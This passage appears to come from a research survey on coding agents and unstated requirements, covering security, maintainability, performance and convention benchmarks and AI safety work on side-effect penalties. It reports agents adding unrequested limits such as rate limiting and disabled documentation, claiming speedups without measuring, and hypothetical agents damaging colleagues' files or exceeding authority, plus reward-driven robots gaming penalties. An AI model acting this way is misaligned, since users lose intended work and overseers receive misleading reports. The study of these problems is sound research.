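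On DualGauge, Farinha had Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solve 59 Python tasks, once with the requirements and once without. With them, the share of tasks that passed all their security tests rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. Security improved on 23 tasks and got worse on three, a difference too large for chance to explain easily. On path traversal, the case most like the invoice endpoint, the agent passed 30 of 34 tests with the requirements and 16 without. Patir and colleagues had concluded that models know about security but apply that knowledge incompletely. Farinha's result suggests that naming the requirement makes a model apply it more thoroughly.

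But a program can pass a security test and still be useless. The number of tasks that passed all the functional tests fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed every test rose from 12 to 18, an increase that could be due to chance.

On BaxBench, Farinha had Claude Opus 4.5 write each of the 28 applications in one Python framework, FastAPI. Without the requirements, 17 solutions worked and were secure (no exploit succeeded), 9 worked but were insecure, and 2 did not work. With them, the numbers were 18, 3 and 7. The share of working solutions that were secure rose from 65% to 86%, about the same as with the oracle prompt (85%), but mainly because fewer insecure solutions worked. The oracle prompt produced many more solutions that were both working and secure (23).

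One test shows a specification failure especially clearly. An attacker can sometimes block a server by sending a text pattern that takes a very long time to process. Farinha's tool returned 41 requirements for this scenario, but none concerned the processing time of such patterns. The model failed the test both with and without these requirements. It passed with the oracle prompt, which named the weakness, so it could write the defence when told what to defend against.

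### Why stricter code failed the tests

With the requirements, the model failed the functional tests on six BaxBench scenarios that it had passed without them. Two were plain mistakes: a validator that rejected every valid input, and a call to a library that was not installed. In the other four, the code was stricter than the task needed. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test registered a user with the password `pass1`. Another would not start because the benchmark's secret key had only 11 characters.

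In the login scenario, for example, the description says that a login request contains an email address and a password. Given the requirements, the model wrote code that rejected requests with any other field. But the test registered a user with a name, email address and password, then reused the same data to log in, so the server rejected the request because of the extra name. The model could not have learned from the description or the requirements that the test would send a name. This is the same defect as an unguessable hidden rule, except that here the test penalises caution.

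In a separate pair of experiments, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 wrote the BaxBench applications, and Farinha reran some of the code with longer passwords, stronger keys and valid card numbers. With FastAPI, the requirements then produced 20 working and secure solutions, compared with 17 without them. With Flask, a second framework, both conditions produced 19. In the original tests, the code written with the requirements had done slightly worse in both frameworks. Farinha chose the new values after seeing the results, so the reruns show that the tests' fixed values matter but cannot establish how much.

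Similarly, 17 of the 23 DualGauge tasks on which security improved failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributed seven of these failures to code that enforced a requirement the test did not expect, four to details that the task left open, four to the software that ran the tests, and two to errors by the model. Patir and colleagues had already noticed failures caused by such open details, even without any added requirements. In 14 of 15 functional failures they examined, the program computed the right thing but returned it in the wrong form, such as an unexpected data structure. The benchmark's combined scores, which stayed below 15% for all ten models they compared, are therefore low partly because of details that nobody had specified.

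The tests are not to blame for everything. Farinha searched the BaxBench solutions and found that the requirements had led the model to limit the rate or size of requests in 16 of the 28 applications and to switch off automatic endpoint documentation in 21. Neither measure appeared in any solution written without the requirements. Some developers would welcome these changes, but others would lose time finding out why the documentation had disappeared. The tests mostly ignore such additions, so the scores are little evidence of whether a user would have wanted them.

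### How far to trust these results

Farinha, the only author, wrote the manual, the database and the tool he was evaluating. No security expert had reviewed the content, and he alone decided why each solution failed. Each experiment used one model and one solution per task. With 28 scenarios on BaxBench, he had only about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one published for the oracle prompt, so the change from 17 to 18 does not rule out a worthwhile gain.

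The DualGauge result has further weaknesses. Farinha took the agent's instructions through seven versions in one evening while trying them on the benchmark, and 33 of the 59 tasks in the final run were among those he had tried. He also had to repair the software that ran the programs, because it had stopped 22 solutions written with the requirements from starting. Before the repair, 11 solutions written with the requirements passed everything, compared with 12 written without them. The language model that judged security also passed two programs that had never run properly. The BaxBench exploits do not have this last problem, and the security results there are in the same direction, but the sample is too small to confirm them.

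The most important omission in Farinha's design is a comparison with BaxBench's general reminder. He compared his requirements with no reminder and with the oracle prompt. Since the general reminder alone accounts for most of the oracle prompt's published gain, it may also account for much of the gain from his requirements. His experiments show that the model could do better when someone brought up security in some detail, but not that it needed the detail.

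### What share of the gap is missing information?

The experiments start from different places, but each finds working solutions that are insecure and measures how many remain when the prompt includes more about security. The BaxBench leaderboard figures are averages over the benchmark's 14 frameworks.

| Tasks and model | Added to the prompt | Working but insecure | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
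| BaxBench leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 | General reminder | 30% → 19% | 56% → 66% |
| BaxBench leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 | Weaknesses the tests check | 30% → 12% | 56% → 69% |
| Farinha's BaxBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 | Requirements from his manual | 9 → 3 of 28 | 17 → 18 of 28 |
| Farinha's BaxBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 | Weaknesses the tests check | 9 → 4 of 28 | 17 → 23 of 28 |
| Farinha's DualGauge run, Claude Opus 4.7 | Requirements from his manual | 13 → 2 of 59 | 12 → 18 of 59 |
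| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | Type of weakness, on top of a general reminder | 45% → 40% | 12% → 15% |

A fall in the third column means that the model wrote fewer insecure solutions that worked, but some of them may have stopped working. The fourth column is a better guide to what information can repair. On the BaxBench leaderboard, the oracle prompt turned a net 12.5 points of the 30-point gap, about two fifths, into working, secure solutions. Another two fifths remained insecure, and the rest of the gap closed only because fewer solutions worked. In Farinha's smaller BaxBench run, the same kind of prompt recovered six of nine. His own requirements recovered one of nine on BaxBench and six of thirteen on DualGauge. The tests penalised strict code in both cases.

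For small, self-contained programs, then, roughly two fifths to two thirds of the gap seems to come from missing information. The share was much smaller on SusVibes, where naming the exact type of weakness recovered 3.3 points out of 45, about 7%. The baseline already included the general reminder, so the comparison leaves out any gain from it. That explains some of the contrast with BaxBench, but 40% of the solutions still worked and were insecure after the agent had been told which type of weakness to avoid.

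Zhao and colleagues also had the agent choose the likely weakness types itself from the full list before writing any code. It chose about seven per task, when on average only one applied. In about 56% of the working but insecure solutions, the agent had chosen the right type and still wrote the flaw. The exercise also lowered the share of working solutions from 57% to 50%.

Part of the unrepaired 40% is probably capability failure. The tasks are larger, and the results get worse as solutions spread across files. When the solution involved a single file, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote 87 working solutions, of which 20 were secure. When it involved more than two files, one of ten was secure. But naming a type of weakness doesn't tell an agent exactly what the code must do. An agent that reads "observable timing discrepancy" in the Django task still has to work out that rejecting an account without a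 usable password must take as long as rejecting any other. Zhao and colleagues did not try a prompt that spelled this out, so it is unknown how many of the remaining failures a more precise instruction would have prevented.

Stating a requirement precisely does not guarantee that an agent will meet it either. Ong and Vikati (2026), of the research group Amplifying, had two agents build small applications from instructions that specified, for example, that only logged-in users could see a list of jobs. They then ran 25 attacks to test whether the applications met the stated requirements. They report that Claude Opus 4.6 met 84.7% of the requirements and GPT-5.4 met 83.3%. Results were much better in FastAPI (92–96%) than in Next.js (73–75%), a JavaScript web framework. The percentages are rough because there were only twelve sessions, but about one in six stated requirements went unmet, and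 missing information cannot explain those failures.

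## Maintainability, performance and project conventions

A test can show whether the invoice endpoint withstands an attack, because the attack either succeeds or fails. It is rarely as clear whether the endpoint reuses the storage module as it should or handles large files well enough. An endpoint that needs ten megabytes of memory per download is better than one that needs fifty, but both may be good enough for a firm with thirty customers, and most developers have never set a number for what is good enough.

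These requirements also conflict with each other. Sending a file in small pieces uses less memory than reading it all at once, but it takes more code, which somebody has to maintain. Keeping recently requested invoices in memory speeds up repeat downloads, but it uses more memory and risks sending an outdated copy. The agent has to choose, and it can't tell from a request for an invoice endpoint what the user would rather give up.

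A poor choice often causes the user problems much later. Suppose the agent ignores the storage module and writes its own code for opening invoices. The download works, so no test fails. A year later, the firm moves its files to another provider. A developer updates the storage module without knowing about the agent's separate code, and customers can no longer download their invoices.

Researchers have therefore asked maintainers to review agents' code, computed scores from the code's text, and timed the programs. All three methods are less reliable than demonstrating a working attack.

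### Code that passes the tests and fails review

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of agents' work on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent submits a patch (a set of edits to the code), which counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers would have merged the patches that passed.

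Four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 of the issues. Two of the maintainers work on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. Nearly all the patches had passed the hidden tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. It asked them to review as they normally would, but not to insist on new tests.

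The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. However, they rated about 85% of the 47 as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over final details on which reviewers differ.

To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the hidden-test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

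The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so part of this spread may come from how strict each reviewer was.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches passed the tests but did not properly fix the issue. Others fixed it but broke other code. The rest were rejected for code quality, which includes wordy code and departures from the project's standards. The 24 points therefore measure more than unstated requirements, since a patch that leaves the bug in place fails a requirement the issue stated.

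The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Code quality can therefore improve with little change in test scores, and vice versa.

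METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on hidden tests and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar size, but METR considers it a robust finding that test scores greatly overstate the time horizon. It is much less sure that maintainers' scores are also rising more slowly than test scores, because that result disappears when only the leading models of each period are included.

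The study may make the agents look worse than they would in practice. An agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a patch after reviewer comments. The maintainers may have recognised some human patches, which were already part of their projects. METR thinks better prompts could resolve many of the complaints about quality, so it does not claim that the models are unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

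### Agents that extend their own code

METR's patches were small, with the human solutions in its sample changing about 17 lines on average, and maintainers judged each patch once. The storage module example concerns a problem that builds up as people keep changing a program. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) set out to measure that build-up in *SlopCodeBench*.

The benchmark has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. The agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program for the first checkpoint. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and must extend its existing program without any memory of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code and must then build on the structure it chose.

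In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool handles only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that starts by writing Python-specific logic throughout the program has a lot to rewrite later. A careful developer might expect other languages to follow, though the first specification does not mention them.

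Orlanski and colleagues computed two scores from the code after every checkpoint. One of them, verbosity, is the share of the program's lines that match any of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. A variable used only once would match one of these patterns.

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, an old measure that counts the independent paths through a function. A function without any branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. The two steps are:

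- mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
- structural erosion = mass of all functions with a complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 4, and one big function with 64 lines and a complexity of 20. Each small function has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, for a total of 160. The big function has a mass of 20 × √64 = 160. Half of the total mass is in the big function, so structural erosion is 0.5.

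Between the first and eighth checkpoints of a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 let the program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240. The function's complexity rose from 13 to 92, and its mass rose about eighteenfold. The model began with Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, then replaced it with a hand-written loop in which each of seven options had its own pair of nearly identical branches. It never moved the repeated logic into a shared function.

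Structural erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. None of the 15 models, which included GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, completed a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. The tests for each checkpoint include those for all earlier ones, so one early mistake can cause failures throughout the rest of the problem.

### Comparison with human projects

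People's programs also become untidy, so Orlanski and colleagues computed the same scores for 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 points in each project's history. The human projects averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for structural erosion, while the agents' programs averaged about twice as much, at 0.44 and 0.68. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program. Little-known projects scored about the same as famous ones.

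The agents' code also got worse faster. Verbosity rose by 0.0144 per checkpoint, compared with 0.0022 per sampled point in the human histories, and structural erosion rose by 0.0264, compared with 0.0053. This comparison is rough, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the gap between two sampled points in a project's history can be almost any size. Verbosity also rose over time in 68% of the human projects with enough history to judge, not far below the agents' 75.5%.

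The verbosity score is biased against agents, since Orlanski and colleagues drew up its 137 patterns partly from wasteful code that agents had produced. But the bias explains little of the score's growth, because duplicated code nearly doubled from the start of a problem to its end, while the density of lines matching the patterns hardly changed. An agent that ignores a storage module ends up duplicating code, which developers disliked long before agents existed.

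It is less certain whether the scores measure a real problem for the user. If structural erosion made code harder to extend, agents should fail more often on the next checkpoint after a high score. But erosion had almost no correlation with the next pass rate (−0.018), and its correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.167. The number of lines predicted both better (−0.212 and 0.502). Agents therefore seem to extend eroded code about as well as other code. A human developer who has to understand a 240-line main function may do worse, but no person tried to extend any of these programs.

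### Asking for clean code

The agents' instructions in the main experiment were to implement a program that fully meets the specification, followed by the sentence "That is all you need to do." This did more than leave quality unstated, because an agent that took the sentence literally had permission to ignore quality.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that mentioned code quality. One, which they call anti-slop, forbade oversized functions and listed habits to avoid, such as unusual defensive checks, deep nesting and long chains of `if` and `else`. The other told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution, and then tidy it. The table shows the anti-slop results for the three models they tested with both prompts.

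| Code | Verbosity | Structural erosion | Checkpoints with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex, plain prompt | 0.46 | 0.64 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, anti-slop prompt | 0.31 | 0.42 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4, plain prompt | 0.33 | 0.51 | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.4, anti-slop prompt | 0.24 | 0.28 | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5, plain prompt | 0.32 | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| GPT 5.5, anti-slop prompt | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
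| 473 human projects | 0.19 | 0.34 | not applicable |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5 wrote code about as concise as the human projects and less eroded. Much of the gap between this model and human developers was therefore a specification failure, since the model could write tidier code when asked.

The instructions improved the initial code quality but did not slow its decline. On average, the quality scores worsened by 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. The agents received the instructions again at every checkpoint, so forgetting does not explain the decline.

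From the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt included an instruction to focus only on adding the new features, which may have contributed to the decline. An agent that followed it would leave an overgrown function alone or add another branch to it, when a developer might have reorganised it. Users want both clean code and no changes beyond the request, and the two seem to conflict here. The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the plan-first prompt included instructions to tidy up and the code still declined.

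The cleaner code was also slightly less likely to work. On average across the three models, the share of checkpoints that passed every test fell by 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 points with the plan-first prompt. Most of the drop with the anti-slop prompt came from GPT 5.5, which went from about 29 fully passed checkpoints to 18. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12%. A developer may accept these drawbacks for a program that will last ten years, but not for one that will last a week.

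### Improving code that already exists

Users can also ask an agent directly to tidy up somebody else's code. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contains 188 such tasks, built from pull requests that developers had merged into 48 popular Python projects. "NFI" stands for non-functional improvement, a change that makes code better without changing what it does. The benchmark covers documentation, error handling, use of up-to-date libraries, coding style and the logic of the code, but not speed.

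Xue and colleagues turned these five aspects into 92 rules that a program can check. One rule requires function names in lower case with underscores, another limits cyclomatic complexity to 10, and another forbids error handling that catches every error without specifying the type expected. A revision's score is the change in the percentage of the relevant aspect's rules that the code satisfies. Logic has 14 rules, for example, so satisfying one more adds about seven points.

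Before counting any improvement, Xue and colleagues checked that the revised code still did what the original did. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed this check in 70.0% of its valid outputs, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex passed in 64.8%. Agents asked to change only the code's quality therefore also changed what it did in roughly a third of their valid outputs.

Among the revisions that passed, agents often did as well as the human developers. Codex and Claude Code both improved error handling and library use by more than the human average, and Codex also did so for style. Every agent fell short on logic. The human changes gained an average of 1.5 points, Codex 1.3 and Claude Code 0.7. These differences are small, since a mean of 1.5 points amounts to about one additional rule for every five tasks.

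The human figure also favours the developers, because Xue and colleagues kept a human change only if it raised the rule score. In the pool they started from, 6,775 changes raised the score, 7,566 lowered it, and 211,914 left it unchanged. So changes that developers made to improve their code, and that other developers accepted, lowered the score slightly more often than they raised it. Either many of those changes served some other purpose, or the rules miss much of what developers mean by better code. Some of the rules are debatable, such as the one forbidding `while True` loops, which plenty of experienced Python programmers use.

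The agents gained less on logic and error handling when changes spanned several files. Codex's gain on logic fell from 1.5 points in single-file tasks to 0.4 in multi-file tasks, and Claude Code's gain on error handling fell from 2.4 points to 0.7. In the invoice example, merging two routes to the same files would be a multi-file change.

### Speed when speed is the task

Performance seems easier to measure than maintainability because software can be timed. Three recent benchmarks, GSO (102 tasks), SWE-Perf (140 tasks) and SWE-fficiency (498 tasks), measure it in real projects. In each task, an agent has to make slow software faster without breaking it, and the benchmark compares its patch with a human expert's. *PerfAgent* (2026) points out that benchmarks based on ordinary issues require only a correct patch. The speed benchmarks state the performance requirement, so a failure on them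 is little evidence of whether an agent would have considered speed unprompted.

*SWE-fficiency* (2025) scores a patch by dividing the agent's speed-up by the expert's. If the expert cuts a five-minute job to one minute (a speed-up of 5) and the agent cuts it to a little over four (a speed-up of 1.2), the agent scores 0.24. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, agents scored no more than about 0.23 overall. On GSO, they solved fewer than 5% of the tasks.

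Agents have since become much better. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined ten publicly available sets of solutions to GSO and SWE-fficiency. They looked at 450 tasks where the expert's speed-up held on every machine they tried. At least one of the ten solutions was as fast as the expert's or faster on 384 of these tasks, and at least one was faster than the original code on 449. Picking the best of ten solutions for each task is generous to the agents, but it shows that current agents can meet the requirement when somebody states it and measures the result.

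Performance is hard to measure because a program's running time depends on the processor, on what else the machine is doing and on which data are in fast memory. Chen and colleagues ran the experts' patches three times on each of four types of cloud computer and checked whether each patch still met the benchmark's own standard for a real speed-up. The patches met it every time for 411 of the 498 SWE-fficiency tasks, 39 of the 102 GSO tasks and 11 of the 140 SWE-Perf tasks.

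Ordinary tests can miss performance differences. The typical expert patch in SWE-Perf changed the running time by 0.03%. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because the benchmark times the projects' existing unit tests. The other two benchmarks use workloads that put more strain on the code. A test that downloads one small invoice takes almost no time whether the endpoint reads the whole file into memory or sends it in pieces, so neither the test's result nor its running time would reveal the difference.

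Even a reliable speed measurement does not determine how to rank agents. Eight sets of solutions appeared on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs in opposite orders. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. In SWE-fficiency, the ten worst tasks can account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in an agent's score. A user who mostly wants to avoid disasters might approve of this weighting, while one who wants the largest average gain would not.

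### Slow code that passes

Correct code can be slower than the code it replaces, and tests of behaviour don't measure speed. *FrontierRefactor* (2026) covers 60 tasks in which agents restructure code with performance in mind. Across these tasks, the share of solutions that preserved the program's behaviour was almost uncorrelated with the share that made it faster (0.042). The new code ran slower than the original in 208 submissions (19.3%). *FrontierRefactor* attributes the slowdowns to a defensive style of coding. Extra checks take time, which adds up in code that runs millions of times.

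That explanation connects speed with security and maintainability. The anti-slop prompt listed unneeded defensive checks as a fault, and several of the security measures described earlier are additional checks. For the invoice endpoint the conflict is negligible, since checking a file name takes far less time than sending a file. In the inner loop of a video encoder, extra checks could slow the program considerably.

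Agents can also believe that they have made code faster when they haven't. In one FrontierRefactor task, an agent working on a parser for YAML, a text format often used for settings files, relied on a small timing test that showed a gain, but the gain disappeared on realistic input. In another task, an agent first found the slow part of the program, then measured its changes repeatedly, and did make the code faster.

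Many agents omit that second step in ordinary projects. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared pull requests by agents and people that were meant to improve performance. The agents included tests or other validation substantially less often. They tended to argue from reading the code that a change should be faster, while people more often reported measurements. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites validation rates of 45.7% for 324 agent pull requests and 63.6% for 83 human ones. It also cites an experiment on 81 performance bugs in software for Microsoft's .NET platform, in which an agent's success rate rose from 3% to 20% when it had to benchmark its own fix.

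Human practice doesn't set a high standard either. According to *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), pull requests from both agents and humans usually mention some validation, but few include measurements or discuss trade-offs. A reviewer may therefore not learn that a faster function uses twice the memory.

All this evidence concerns work in which speed was the goal. It shows that agents can often meet a performance requirement, and that they and their users frequently fail to check whether it has been met. These benchmarks were not designed to measure how often agents add needless delay to a feature when nobody has mentioned speed.

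### Conventions that the user has written down

A convention is a way of doing things that a project follows, such as a folder layout or a choice of database. The invoice request doesn't mention the convention that downloads go through the storage module, but a user could add it in one sentence. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) measured what happens when users add such sentences.

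Their agents had to build the server for a small publishing site, with articles, comments, user profiles and tags. Every task used the same formal description of what the server should do, and a single set of 291 checks tested its behaviour. Only the rules about how to build it changed:

- The architecture rule required four separate layers, for handling requests, for the business logic, for the data structures and for access to stored data. A layer could use only the layers below it.
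- The database rule required either PostgreSQL or SQLite, two widely used database systems.
- The third rule required a particular object-relational mapper, a library that lets a program treat database records as ordinary objects instead of writing queries by hand.

At level L0, the agent only had to use a given web framework, the library that supplies a server's basic structure. L1 added one of the rules, L2 added two, and L3 added all three. Eight frameworks and every valid combination of rules gave 80 tasks. Dente and colleagues wrote each rule into the prompt and used separate programs to check whether the finished code obeyed it. A run that broke a rule scored zero.

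Eight of the combinations of model and agent framework passed more than half of the checks at L0. Their average results at each level were as follows.

| Level | Stated rules besides the web framework | Average share of behaviour checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | 78% |
| L1 | One | 67% |
| L2 | Two | 53% |
| L3 | Three | 49% |

The average loss from L0 to L3 was 30 points, and individual losses ranged from about 14 to 46. GPT-5.2 fell from 78% to 27% at L2, then rose to 48% at L3. Dente and colleagues suggest that, for this model, naming the object-relational mapper removed some ambiguity about how to access the data.

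The agents had been given the rules, so missing information cannot explain this loss. Breaking the rules explains little of it. When Dente and colleagues recalculated the scores without the penalty for breaking a rule, the average decline shrank only from 30 points to 28. At most 0.7% of the runs that passed the tests violated a rule. The agents built the server in the prescribed way, and it worked less well. A user who writes down every convention can therefore get compliance but lose function. Similarly, Farinha's security requirements led to safer programs, but fewer of them worked.

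The 30-point drop, though, overstates the effect of following conventions in general. When Dente and colleagues compared tasks that differed in a single rule, requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points, SQLite by 14 and the architecture rule by 9, while requiring an object-relational mapper made almost no difference. An agent without a database rule may keep all its data in the program's memory, which is simpler. Once it has to use a database, it also has to design tables and write correct queries, so the task is harder. Wrong queries and database errors were the leading causes of the failures that Dente and colleagues analysed. The architecture rule is closer to what developers usually mean by a convention, so 9 points is probably a better estimate of the effect of following one.

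The agents also had trouble with conventions that came from the framework instead of the prompt. Dente and colleagues tested three of the models on all 80 tasks. On average, these models passed around 50% of the checks with Express, Koa and Flask, where the programmer spells out most of what happens, and about 25% with Django and FastAPI, which do more automatically based on names and type declarations. Another framework, Fastify, by default rejects certain requests that arrive without content. That default caused half of the logic errors that MiniMax-M2.5 made in the runs they examined. An agent could have discovered this behaviour by sending such a request to its own server.

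### Conventions that the agent has to find

Dente and colleagues also built 20 tasks that resemble the invoice request more closely. They took five existing versions of the same publishing server, each already using a layered architecture, PostgreSQL and an object-relational mapper, and removed a feature such as comments. The agent received a description of the server's behaviour and one sentence telling it to add what was missing. It had to learn the project's conventions from the code.

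The share of successful first attempts ranged from 13% for Qwen3-Coder-Next to 55% for GPT-5.2. These scores do not show how much of the difficulty came from the unstated conventions, because Dente and colleagues had no version of the same tasks with the conventions spelled out. They acknowledge that other features may have made the tasks hard. The agents also had working examples of every layer to copy, which they lacked when building a server from nothing.

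The behaviour checks would not catch every violation. If an agent wrote its own database queries for comments and bypassed the layer that the rest of the server uses, every comment could still appear in the right place. METR's maintainers read the code itself, and one reason they rejected patches was that the code departed from the project's standards. They were judging patches of a few lines, in projects they knew well. A developer who accepts hundreds of lines from an agent after a glance at the finished page is much less likely to notice that the project now does the same thing in two ways.

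## Side effects: damage to things the request did not mention

An agent can also do harm outside the code that the user asked for. For example, it might write a good invoice endpoint but overwrite a colleague's settings file because the file stopped its tests from running. A reviewer who looked only at the endpoint would miss the damage. AI safety researchers were discussing this kind of harm years before coding agents came into wide use. Their standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase in its path because its task didn't mention the vase.

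*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. Its designers train it with a reward, a number it learns to make as large as possible. A vase of water stands in the shortest path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. Designers who think of the vase beforehand can subtract reward for breaking it. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and the designers can't list every possible disruption.

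An objective that covers only one aspect of the environment gives no weight to the others, so a robot may break a vase for even a tiny advantage. Amodei and colleagues think designers usually mean something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for problems of this kind, uses the term "implicit safety constraints" for these unstated requirements about everything except the task.

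### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is a change that the task did not call for and that people would object to. Breaking eggs is not a side effect of making an omelette, because the task requires it. Amodei and colleagues point out that there is also no need to avoid an unrequested change that everyone likes. For example, few teams would mind if an agent corrected a spelling mistake in an error message next to the code it was editing.

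Side effects differ from poor quality in the requested thing, and a rough way to tell them apart is to see whether removing that thing stops the trouble. Deleting a slow invoice endpoint ends the slowness, but it does not bring back a colleague's test data that the agent wiped while building the endpoint. The test is only rough because an endpoint that uses up the server's memory also hurts customers on other pages, and deleting it would end that side effect too.

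Side effects also differ from overeager actions, which are steps an agent takes towards the user's goal that go beyond what the user authorised. An agent that opens a password file without authorisation has overstepped, even if it changes nothing. An agent can also cause a side effect without exceeding its authority, for example by editing a shared function exactly as the user asked and breaking a page that relied on the old behaviour.

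Side effects do not always mean that the objective was wrong. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that they can occur when a system's objective matches the user's goals but the system does not know enough about its surroundings. Its examples of side effects include a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. Damage by a coding agent is therefore evidence of an outer alignment problem only if the agent's objective, and not its ignorance, led to it.

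People may fail to forbid an action because they do not believe the system could do it. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a robot jumping onto a table. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know that the agent can reach the live customer database will not tell it to keep away. The paper also proves that a better-worded objective sometimes cannot help. In its example, a supervisor has confused a safe switch with an unsafe one, so any objective that looks right to the supervisor makes the robot press the wrong switch. In the same way, if a developer wrongly believes that a command clears a test copy of the database rather than the live one, every instruction that seems correct to them is dangerous.

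### Penalising change

Amodei and colleagues suggested giving the robot a general preference for disturbing less, so that designers need not list every vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the idea as follows:

- total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty is large enough that the agent won't break a vase to save a few seconds, but small enough that it will still break eggs to make an omelette. The designers have to choose the baseline and d, and a bad choice of either leads to strange behaviour.

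The obvious baseline for measuring side effects is the state in which the robot started, but this can give the robot a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so the robot has an incentive to take the sushi away. A coding agent with this baseline might undo a change that a colleague merged while the agent was working.

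Comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had never acted solves that problem but creates another. Suppose the robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to its destruction. The vase is broken in the comparison world, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase is safe. After collecting its reward, the robot puts the vase back on the belt to end the penalty.

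Krakovna and colleagues favour a third baseline, the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing at its latest step. They project both this world and the actual one into the future to catch delayed damage. But doing nothing can cause harm. A robot driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, and compared with a crash, coffee spilled in the car doesn't count as damage.

### Relative reachability

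The simplest choice for the measure d is whether the robot could still get back to the baseline. This is too crude because it treats every irreversible act as equally bad, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability instead counts how many states the robot has put out of reach. R(s; x) expresses how easily the robot can get from state s to state x. In the simplest version it is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it cannot. For a current state s and a baseline s′, the penalty is the average loss over all states x:

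- d(s; s′) = average over all x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

A room with two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states if we ignore everything else. When both vases are whole, the robot can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the four states, so the penalty is 0.75. The crude measure gives a penalty of 1 in both cases.

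Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided all the bad incentives that Krakovna and colleagues tested for. They tested it in gridworlds, which are boards of a few squares on which a simulated robot moves one square at a time. The exact calculation needs the reachability of every state from every other state, which they say is not feasible beyond such environments, and a software repository has far more possible states than a gridworld.

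### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measure what the robot could still achieve instead of which states it could reach. They assume that designers will notice mistakes and correct the reward later. Until then, the robot should avoid anything that would make the corrected goal harder to achieve. The robot does not know that goal, but breaking a vase makes many goals harder to achieve, and the correct one may well be among them.

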